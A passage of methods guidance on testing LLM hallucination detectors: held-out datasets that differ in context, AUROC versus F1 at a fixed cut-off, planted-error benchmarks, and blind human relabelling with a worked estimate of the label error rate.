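A held-out dataset should also match the training data in whether it supplies a context, and ideally in its labelling rules. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) tested a detector called GURI on new models and new datasets. When both changed at once, GURI did no better on average than a simple confidence score from the new model. But one of the datasets supplied a context and two didn't, so, as the paper notes, its comparisons can't separate the effect of a new dataset from the effect of having a context.

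It is best to report both AUROC and F1 at the original cut-off. If F1 falls but AUROC doesn't, the detector still ranks the answers well and may only need a new cut-off. If both fall on every new dataset, the detector has probably learned something specific to its training data. If all detectors fail on one dataset, including judges that do well on others, that dataset's labels are worth checking.

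For a benchmark with planted errors, an easier first test is to have a different model plant them, as in *HalluPeer*. A large drop in a detector's score would mean that it had learned patterns specific to one model's errors.

#### Re-check a sample of labels

The last step is to have people recheck the answers on which the detector and the label disagree. The reviewers shouldn't know which verdict came from the detector and which from the label. It also helps to collect disagreements from different kinds of detector, since corrections based only on disagreements with LLM judges will tend to favour LLM judges.

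Reviewing a random sample of the answers on which the detectors and the label agree is just as important, because both can be wrong. Suppose they disagree on 20% of the answers, and reviewers find the label wrong in 40% of the disagreements and 3% of the agreements. The label's estimated error rate is then 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.03 = 10.4%. Reviewing only the disagreements would have given 8%.

Sometimes reviewers still disagree after discussion. The builder can then score each detector twice, counting the disputed answers as hallucinated the first time and as clean the second. If a different detector scores highest the second time, the benchmark can't show which one is better until the builder decides how strict the definition of hallucination should be.
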